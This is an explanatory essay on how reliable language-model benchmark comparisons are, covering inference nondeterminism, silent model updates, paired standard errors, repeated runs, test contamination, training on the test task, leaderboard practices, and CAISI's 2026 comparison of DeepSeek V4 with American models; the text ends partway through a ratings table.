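Thinking Machines argues that the variation in language models' replies comes mostly from changes in batch size, not from cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which had been a common explanation. When its engineers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, they got identical numbers every time, and the numbers changed only when the batch size did. They then wrote code that adds in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman came out identical. The code is slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short replies on a smaller model. An evaluator can use such code for an open-weight model on their own computer, but can't install it on a company's servers.

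Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes tests with the same seed and no sampling on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy on programming problems still varied, though much less when the computer stored numbers in 32 bits instead of the usual 16. BF16, a 16-bit format, rounds heavily because it keeps only two or three significant digits.

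Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and report differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems. The hardware probably accounts for only part of this. If each cluster's score is the average of ten runs, as in their other tests on these problems, chance alone would typically separate the best and worst clusters by four or five points.

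Identical replies may also be the wrong goal for an evaluator. They make it easier to check someone else's work, but a score from one fixed set of replies still depends on near-ties that could have gone the other way. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), which proposes a low-overhead way to bring replies at different precisions closer together, notes that "a repeatable but wrong model remains wrong". Averaging over several runs gives a better estimate of what a user will get.

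### Models that change between two tests

Repeated runs don't help if the company replaces the model between them. In the best-known example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime.

| Model | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
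| GPT-4 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.6% | 76.2% |

GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by 34 points in March and trails it by 25 in June, with the same questions and the same prompt. The details suggest a change in how GPT-4 answered rather than the decline in mathematical ability that many readers inferred. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's average reply fell from 638 characters in March to about four in June, which is just "[No]". The June version called nearly every number composite, which gets half the marks on a balanced test. If Chen and colleagues had drawn numbers at random from 1,000 to 20,000, only about 11% would have been prime, and the June version would have scored about 89%. Part of GPT-3.5's improvement also came from a change in how it answered. In March it tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards, so its reply counted as wrong even when the reasoning ended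 at the right answer.

OpenAI offered both versions under their dates, so an evaluator could choose between them, but other changes come without a new name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 that made Claude's replies worse. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A benchmark run on Claude in those weeks could have mixed normal replies with ones degraded by the faults.

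Chauvin and colleagues propose a cheap check that uses the near-ties described above. At temperature τ, the probabilities of two tokens with scores z₁ and z₂ have the ratio

p₁ / p₂ = e^((z₁ − z₂)/τ).

If the scores are equal, each token appears half the time. If an update to the model then raises z₁ by 0.001, the ratio at a temperature of 0.0001 becomes e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1, and the second token almost never appears. To detect such updates, a tester sends many random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. Later, the tester sends the same inputs again and compares how often each token appears.

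The tests covered 131 combinations of model and provider, spanning 78 models and 34 providers. For most combinations, finding suitable inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests, each for a single token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method from some of the same researchers. That method can detect a single step of additional training, but it needs log-probabilities, which many providers withhold.

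An evaluator could run such a check before and after a benchmark. A positive result would show that something had changed, possibly only the chips, but it wouldn't show that the score would be different. A simpler precaution is to test all the models within the same few days. Anyone who adds a new model to an older table should rerun at least some of the models already in it.

### What identical questions buy

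If two models answer the same questions, one can compare them question by question. Suppose models A and B each answer the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond once:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 138 | 22 | 160 |
| A wrong | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Total | 146 | 52 | 198 |

A scores 80.8% and B scores 73.7%, so A leads by 7.1 points. A reader with only the two percentages has to treat them as separate samples, which gives the gap a standard error of 4.2 points and a 95% interval from −1.2 to 15.3. The interval includes zero, so A's lead could be luck.

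Treating the samples as separate allows for the possibility that A happened to get easier questions than B. That can't have happened here, because both got the same ones. The 168 questions on which the models agree contribute nothing to the gap, which comes entirely from the 22 that only A solved and the 8 that only B solved. With b = 22 and c = 8, the paired standard error is

The standard error of the difference in accuracy between the two chatbots is √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n ) = √( [ 30/198 − (14/198)² ] / 198 ) = 2.7 points, where n is the number of questions, b is the number that only the first chatbot answered correctly, and c is the number that only the second answered correctly.

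The interval is now 1.7 to 12.4, and A's lead is statistically significant. With separate samples, reaching the same precision would take about 470 questions per model.

Pairing helps because models tend to find the same questions hard. If A's and B's results were unrelated, they would both have solved only about 118 questions, not 138. Miller gives an equivalent formula that uses the correlation r between the two models' marks,

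SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B,

where r is 0.58 in this example. He recommends publishing r, or the paired standard error itself, for each pair of models. If r is zero, pairing gains nothing.

Readers often have only the total scores, but they can still estimate the paired standard error of the gap. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, this error is about as large as the ordinary standard error of one model's score on many benchmarks. For A that is 2.8 points, very close to the 2.7 in the example. On GPQA-Diamond, two models near 80% would need a gap of about 5.5 points to be statistically significant in a paired comparison, against about 8 points otherwise.

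The questions have to be exactly the same, however. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, because of technical trouble with the rest. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 67% to 71%. A comparison with a rival that was run on all 500 should leave the same 23 problems out of the rival's score.

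Pairing needs no extra queries because it uses the individual marks that the evaluation code has already produced. Even so, when 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024 for *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), they found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### More questions or more runs

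The paired standard error still combines chance error from the choice of questions and from the models' randomness. For example, two models might both average 80% on GPQA-Diamond, one by getting the same questions right in every run and the other by having an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. After one run, both scores have a standard error of 2.8 points. After ten runs, the second model's standard error falls to 0.9 points, but the first model's is still 2.8 because all ten of its runs had the same results.

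Real models are somewhere in between. If each of n questions gets K answers, the variance of the score is

(V_questions + V_runs / K) / n.

V_questions measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question, and V_runs is the average variance of its answers to a single question. Adding questions reduces both parts of the score's variance, while adding runs reduces only the part from V_runs.

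Miller uses this to calculate the smallest true gap that a paired comparison will detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 198 questions and plausible values for the variances, this gap falls from 13.2 points with one run per model to 7.5 with ten. An unlimited number of runs would lower it only to 6.6. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 969 questions even if the models had no randomness at all. So GPQA-Diamond can't reliably separate two models 3 points apart, no matter how many times each model is run, unless they agree on the questions more closely than Miller assumes.

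They often do. Wang measured both parts and found that, in paired comparisons, the chance error from runs is usually larger than the error from the choice of questions. On MATH-500, the standard error from the questions is typically less than half the one from the runs. If it were exactly half for A and B, the 2.7-point standard error from the example would shrink like this:

| Runs per model | Standard error of the gap |
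|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 1.2 |

Most of the benefit of repeated runs comes from the first few. Epoch AI compromised on four runs per provider to save money, but says that 8 to 32 are usual for benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond.

A single run is close to useless on shorter tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and found differences of up to 15 points between runs of the same model. They call this figure a standard deviation, but it is presumably the range, since the standard deviation for 30 independent answers can't be more than about 9 points. They recommend at least ten runs on tests of this size.

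They then retested several models that developers had made by further training the same small DeepSeek model. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several mathematics tests. Averaged over ten runs on AIME 2024, the first OpenRS model scored 28.9% and the original DeepSeek model scored 28.7%. Another model, DeepScaleR, was better, averaging 37.0%. But its scores varied so much that, with only one run of each model, it would have scored below the original about 15% of the time. The ten runs can't show whether DeepScaleR's lead depends on those 30 problems. The best evidence on that is the next year's competition, where it again led by 8 points.

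Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation between runs. Suppose that at temperature one, a model's chance of success on a true-or-false test is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Then V_questions is 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, so V_runs is zero but V_questions is 1/4. The total is the same, but more runs can no longer reduce it. In the tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, lower temperatures also tended to reduce accuracy. They would choose the best temperature for each model, which is a best-effort comparison in this one respect.

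Whether the error should include V_questions depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on exactly these questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. Only intervals for generalized accuracy have to allow for the choice of questions, which makes them wider, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

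Most readers want generalized accuracy, since they don't plan to ask a chatbot the exact 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. Wang points out that the exact questions matter mainly in special cases, such as a driving test with a published list of questions. The usual standard error formula fits generalized accuracy but makes the intervals too wide for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond and two other benchmarks, and analysed the results with a generalized linear mixed model. Like PromptEval's formula for prompts, the mixed model estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to plain averages but had narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on assumptions, such as how the difficulties are distributed, but the method provides some ways to check them.

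According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, chemistry was the hardest of the three GPQA-Diamond subjects for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to how hard the questions were for the models. The method also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. On two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83%. On the penguin task, which asks about small tables of data on penguins, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic task, which asks whether an argument is logically valid, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. An evaluator with money for extra queries would therefore gain more from repeated runs on the logic task than on the penguin task, where new questions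 are needed more.

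## Giving every model the same training before the test

An evaluator can hold the questions, the prompt, the provider and the number of runs constant, but can't control what each model learned before the test. Developers choose their own training data and often keep it secret. One model may have been trained on a hundred thousand multiple-choice questions and another mostly on web pages.

Suppose model A knows the answers to 70% of the questions in a four-option test, and model B knows 75%. A has had a lot of practice with lettered options, so when it knows the answer, it picks the right letter 95% of the time. B manages this only 80% of the time. On all other questions, both guess. If k is the share of questions a model knows and f is the share of those on which it copes with the format, its score is

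kf + (1 − kf)/4.

A scores 74.9% and B scores 70.0%. With enough practice to reach 95% as well, B would score 78.4% and overtake A. The original result correctly shows that A does better on the test, but a reader who takes it as a measure of knowledge will wrongly conclude that A knows more.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes the same point about students. A weaker student who crammed for an exam can outscore a better one who didn't, so anyone looking for the better student has to adjust for preparation. To make this adjustment for language models, Hardt's group has tried giving every model the same training for the task before testing it.

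### When the test is in the training data

Contamination, where the training data includes the test itself, is the crudest form of preparation. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, trained on text that included varying numbers of copies of the MATH test set. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so a chatbot a thousand times larger than these might need far fewer copies for a similar gain.

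*BAITBENCH* (2026) lists several less direct ways test questions can influence a model. Texts from one source can end up in both the training and the test data. The training data can contain paraphrases of test questions, which a search for matching strings will miss. And a developer who repeatedly submits models to the same hidden test gradually learns about it from the scores.

Evaluators may even cause contamination themselves. Another paper called *Position* (2023), on key claims in language-model research, points out that thousands of researchers had sent their trickiest test cases to OpenAI's programming interface. Until spring 2023, OpenAI could by default use such data for training. Nobody outside the company knows how much OpenAI used, but a model may have seen a question even if nobody has published it.

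When training data is public, researchers can at least search it for test items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the training data of Ai2's OLMo 2 for 13-word sequences from two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. They found the first sentence of 72% of the items in one round of ANLI, a test based on Wikipedia passages, and of 21% of the items in MNLI. But they found only 1% to 4% of the longer second sentences, so the data mostly contained the source texts and not the test items themselves.

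The usual check for closed models is to write new questions of the same kind. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, scored up to 10 percent higher on the GSM8K mathematics problems than on newly written problems like them. The new problems may simply be harder, so it is more informative to compare how much different models drop. If one model falls from 80% to 70% and another from 75% to 74%, harder questions are unlikely to explain the nine-point difference between the drops.

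The article concludes that the models had apparently seen GSM8K's test problems "or similar problems". Which of the two they had seen matters a great deal for judging a developer's conduct.

### Practice that breaks no rule

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses the term "training on the test task" for any training that draws on knowledge of what the tests will ask for. A developer can do this without seeing any test questions. For instance, the developers of Qwen and of later OLMo models included instructions and answers in the main training data. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mix for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by trying different mixes and checking benchmark scores.

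Developers can also automate the choice of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) trains a small classifier to recognise documents that resemble benchmark examples, runs it over the whole collection and by default keeps only the best-scoring 10% of the text. The model's score can improve even if that text contains no test items.

Developers train chatbots on questions and answers because people want chatbots that answer questions well, so the practice would be hard to forbid. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to training at high altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban altitude training afterwards, and other athletes took it up.

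### Newer and older models after the same training

To find out how much this preparation matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and no reported fine-tuning. They split the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because practices like those above start to appear in reports on models from about that time. Moving the cutoff by a few months made no important difference.

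Newer models often have more computation behind them, so the comparison has to allow for that. The usual estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Llama 2 70B trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B is much smaller but trained on about 15 trillion, which gives 7.2 × 10²³, so the two count as similar. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fitted the formula

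accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where r is the score from guessing, c is the point below which models only guess, and α is how quickly accuracy rises with computation after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data and tested them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models often improved greatly, some of them from chance-level scores, while newer models improved much less. The newer models' lead shrank and was no longer statistically significant on either test.

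The result could still have come from contamination, so the group also compared questions with lettered answer options to the cloze format, in which the model never sees them.

| Test | Newer models' lead as released | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, lettered options | about 7 points | not significant |
| GSM8K | about 19 points | not significant |
| MMLU, cloze | not significant | – |
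| ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, cloze | not significant | – |
| ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, lettered options | roughly as on MMLU | not significant |

The newer models led on ARC only when they had to choose a letter, and the lead disappeared after training on other multiple-choice questions. If they had memorised ARC's questions and answers, we would expect them to lead in the cloze format too. These results are strong evidence that the newer models' advantage on these tests was mostly skill with the format, as in the example of A and B.

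In another experiment, the group used only older models and fine-tuned copies of them. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had beaten the older ones. When both got further training on the same data, the difference vanished again. The method can therefore remove an advantage that the experimenters created, which is a useful check because they knew its cause.

The interpretation is less clear for GSM8K. Choosing a letter has little to do with knowing law or chemistry, but a model that works through 600,000 mathematics examples is presumably learning mathematics. If a newer model started with a 19-point lead because its developer had taught it to solve such problems, the lead is a real advantage for anybody who needs them solved, but equal fine-tuning removes it from the comparison.

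The 56 models also changed rank, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, with largest moves of 21 and 16 places. Some of these moves will be due to chance, since many of the models have similar scores. But before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, an older family from EleutherAI, at any given amount of computation. After fine-tuning, all three scored nearly the same for the same amount of computation.

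Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found much the same with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, and the problem also affected five harder benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Developers still made progress, since Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with a ninth of the parameters, which makes it far cheaper to run.

### Do the rankings agree afterwards?

Hardt argues in his essay that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Accuracy changes even between similar datasets, but in image recognition, the models that did best on one dataset generally did best on others. Rankings of language models don't show this stability, and his group suspected that unequal preparation was part of the reason.

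Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The models came from six families and had up to 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks included seven of the nine GLUE tasks, GSM8K, and tests of medicine and everyday reasoning. For each combination of model and benchmark, the procedure was:

1. Test the model as released, without examples in the prompt.
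2. Fine-tune a fresh copy on the benchmark's training split, using at most 50,000 examples, for five passes through the data. Do this separately with three learning rates, which set how strongly each example changes the model.
3. Keep the version that does best on the validation split.
4. Run that version on the test split, and rank all 61 models by the results.

This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The group then compared the rankings from every pair of benchmarks with Kendall's τ,

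τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 if two benchmarks rank all the models identically and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs. The average τ rose from 0.52 for the released models to 0.76 after fine-tuning, and τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed on average on about 24% of the 1,830 pairs of models (439 pairs) before fine-tuning and 12% (220 pairs) after.

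Agreement also improved between benchmarks that are supposed to test the same thing:

| Type of benchmark | τ, models as released | τ, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Everyday reasoning | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Question answering | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Physics, biology and chemistry | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The mathematics row is based on only two benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA. The selection of benchmarks may also have helped the method a little. Zhang and colleagues left out six because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, and the method would probably have done worse on those. But the improvement on nearly all the remaining pairs is too consistent for this to be the main explanation.

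Zhang and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning itself creates the ranking. They collected text from 2025, after all the models had been released, and measured how well each model predicted it. For base models, the ranking on this text before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78, so the order already existed in the base models. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, which tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text while raising their benchmark scores.

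A single underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% afterwards, and models trained with more computation scored higher on it. So after the same fine-tuning, the 24 benchmarks mostly measure one thing. This helps a company pick a model to build on, but it is less helpful to somebody who wants to know which chatbot translates well and which is better at mathematics, because the fine-tuning removes much of that difference.

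The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and most of the large ones will score higher than most of the small ones on any sensible test. Rankings probably agree less for models of similar size, which people usually have to choose between.

### Chatbots that outsiders can't train

The method requires the evaluator to fine-tune the models, and some companies don't make this easy. Zhang and colleagues reply that those companies are at fault, and that such evaluations would give them a reason to be more open. That may be right in the long run, but it doesn't help anyone comparing today's leading chatbots, most of which are closed. Even if a company sells fine-tuning, outsiders can't easily check that its service does the same thing as a rival's.

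A more basic objection is that people use chatbots as released. If a chatbot answers badly today, knowing that it would answer well after 50,000 training examples doesn't help its user. Zhang and colleagues accept this and want evaluators to report "model potential", their term for what they measure, alongside ordinary scores. They argue that potential matters more to developers, who have to choose a base model or a half-trained version to continue with, and to companies that will adapt a model anyway.

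When BERT was widely used, evaluators normally trained all the models on the same data before comparing them. That changed after GPT-3 made prompting with a few examples popular. In 2023, users had to choose between a fine-tuned BERT and ChatGPT with no task-specific training. Fine-tuning every model on the same data is largely a return to the older practice, except that the models now have very different amounts of earlier training.

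This training is also expensive. With three learning rates, the experiment needed about 4,400 runs. Zhang and colleagues think evaluators could save some money by using fewer benchmarks, since model rankings agree better across them after the training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that the training has to be substantial to make the comparison fair, so an evaluator can't save much by training on only a handful of examples.

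Many newer benchmarks have no training data, so Zhang and colleagues ask future benchmark makers to supply some. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a way to adjust each model without training data, by using reinforcement learning at test time, which rewards some of the model's answers over others. After this adjustment, the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA agreed much better, as they do after ordinary fine-tuning, and the results on a reasoning benchmark were more stable. The evaluator still has to be able to change the model.

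There is also a theoretical argument for equal training. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a leaderboard as a game between developers and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The paper proves that current benchmarks lead to games without one, so some developer always has a reason to prepare differently. If the evaluator tunes every model before the test, there is exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. Extra preparation for the test gains a developer little if every model is about to receive the same training. It is unclear how closely real developers fit the paper's assumptions, since they also care about how their models perform for customers.

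### Private trials on a public leaderboard

Some developers can also get more attempts at a test than others. On Chatbot Arena, users write a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models from these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies could test several private versions of a model at once and didn't have to publish them all. Its audit found 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard.

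A developer that publishes only the best of many versions gets a higher rating partly by luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and each rating has a standard error of 5 points. The highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average. If Arena counted only votes cast after publication, this inflation would disappear. But the developer would still have an advantage over a rival that entered only one model, because it would have learned which of its 27 versions Arena users like best.

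Private trials are not inherently unfair. They help developers find out what people prefer, and if every company may enter as many versions as it likes, the rule is the same for all. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* says the option is not an officially stated policy, and a company can't use an option it hasn't heard of. A fair leaderboard would have to state the rule, limit the number of trials, and preferably show how many versions each company tested.

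### Keeping the questions hidden

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should lock their test data away, but they put it on the internet, and the field still made enormous progress. According to the October interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not beyond repair.

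The main alternative to his group's remedy is the old advice to hide the questions. This works for closed chatbots too, and it tests them as released. Most benchmarks don't hide their questions. CodeSOTA's *Every lab quotes the same benchmarks. How many can you train on?* counts 47 benchmarks that leading developers cite. Of these, 33 are fully open and only 13 have hidden questions, private grading or live votes.

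Governments have started to run hidden tests. The US comparison of DeepSeek V4 with American models, for instance, used non-public benchmarks. On 27 July 2026, NIST also announced a standing programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute new datasets, and NIST tests leading models on them and reports back. Developers can submit their own models and see how they compare with others under the same scoring, but they can't see the test data.

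So far AITE covers very little of what people use chatbots for. It starts with models that process both images and text, in three areas: quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST plans to add language tasks later. The first of four phases, testing a small number of outside models, was due to start in summer 2026. Participation is voluntary. NIST warns that results on so few datasets may not predict how a model performs elsewhere.

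Hiding the questions also makes mistakes harder to find. If MMLU's questions had been hidden, outsiders could not have found the fault in LLaMA's MMLU score. A wrong answer key in a hidden dataset may go unnoticed for years unless the organiser pays independent reviewers to check it.

Test questions may not stay hidden. To test a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them. Repeated submissions also leak information, even if nobody sees a question, because a developer can submit several versions and keep the one that scores best. An organiser can slow these leaks by limiting attempts and regularly replacing questions, but then has to rerun the earlier models after each replacement.

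A hidden test also doesn't stop developers from training on the test task. A developer who knows that the test consists of multiple-choice questions on genomics can train a model on thousands of other such questions. For models that outsiders can fine-tune, an organiser could deal with both problems by publishing a training set, tuning every model on it and keeping the test answers secret. The GLUE benchmark already offered most of this in 2018.

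## The US government's 2026 comparison of DeepSeek V4 with American models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests AI models. In April 2026 it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with American models on nine benchmarks. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested a much smaller gap. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the comparison, but CAISI published enough detail to trace most of the disagreement to the choice of benchmarks.

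### Equal tools and budgets, separate settings

CAISI combined a same-input comparison with a best-effort one. On the benchmarks where a model writes and runs code over many steps, every model worked in the same scaffold, the ReAct agent that comes with the free evaluation software Inspect. Every model also had the same budget, which was 1 million weighted tokens on two of these benchmarks and 500,000 on the third. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model, gives the weights:

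weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Total input matters because an agent typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct input tokens, but repetition brings its total input to 20 million. It has used 200,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 692,000 weighted tokens, which is within the larger budget but over the smaller one.

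The weights roughly follow commercial prices, since providers charge less for input than for output and very little for repeated input. But the proportions differ between companies, so runs with the same budget can cost different amounts. At the prices CAISI lists, the run in this example would cost about $2.67 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and $1.68 with V4, if all the repeated input counts as cached.

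Other settings depended on the model. CAISI followed DeepSeek's recommendations for V4's temperature, system message and length limits, and for whether to keep its earlier reasoning in the conversation. It also set reasoning effort to the highest level, called "max" for V4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and "xhigh" for the two OpenAI models. Each company defines its own levels, so the highest levels may not use similar amounts of computation.

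According to the July report, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 with its system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower its capability scores. GPT-5.5's scores in the two reports agree after rounding, so the May figures probably come from the same runs. If so, they are for a version of GPT-5.5 that ordinary customers can't use, which matters most for the hacking tasks.

CAISI ran V4 itself on rented servers. This avoided the faults that Epoch AI found at commercial providers, but CAISI could have made similar mistakes. To check its setup, it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score. If V4 had scored much lower than DeepSeek reported, the server would have been the likely cause.

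The check can catch only some faults. V4's score on GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of 2.1 points, so a small loss would go unnoticed. The benchmark also consists of single questions without tools, so an error in how the server passes on a tool request could ruin a long programming task without affecting the GPQA score. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also reproduced a mathematics score, but that wouldn't reveal a tool problem either.

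### Near ties and wide gaps

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
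| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, and PortBench, in which the model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI used a set of its puzzles that few outsiders have seen.

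GPT-5.4 mini has no score on ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI mentions technical problems with that run. V4 attempted only some of the hacking challenges, and CAISI used those results to estimate its score on the full set.

GPT-5.5 and V4 nearly tie on mathematics, with gaps of at most three points, and V4 beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. The gaps between GPT-5.5 and V4 are also fairly small on the two science benchmarks and SWE-Bench Verified. On FrontierScience, the standard errors in the July report allow the five-point difference to be chance. Then come gaps of 39 points on the hacking challenges, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. Averaging those three benchmarks separately from the other six gives two very different pictures:

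| Average of | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six benchmarks with small gaps | 91.8 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| The three with large gaps | 76.0 | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| All nine, counted equally | 86.6 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| All nine, with each domain counted equally | 83.1 | 70.7 | 63.1 |

An evaluator who ran only the first six would have found V4 about as good as Opus 4.6 and four points behind GPT-5.5. One who ran only the other three would have found it 16 points behind Opus 4.6 and 35 behind GPT-5.5.

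The three hard benchmarks arguably deserve more attention. GPT-5.5 solved every OTIS-AIME problem, so even a much better model could not have scored higher, and a near tie there is weak evidence of equal ability. But this ceiling explains only part of the pattern. GPT-5.5 still fails about a fifth of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, which leaves room for a wide gap, yet V4 trails by only seven points on the first and five on the second.

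### How nine benchmarks became one number

CAISI combined the results with an approach inspired by item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing. When students take different exams, a plain percentage is unfair to those who got the harder one. IRT therefore estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. As in PromptEval's formula for prompts, the probability that model i solves task j is

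pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The estimates are the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and failures.

CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. If the calculation had used only the nine benchmarks in the table, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond would each have counted for a fifth of the total, and each mathematics test for a fifteenth. In the averages of plain percentages above, such weighting increases GPT-5.5's lead over V4 from 14 points to 20. The actual fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, so the shares may have been different.

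CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess:

| Model | Rating | 95% margin |
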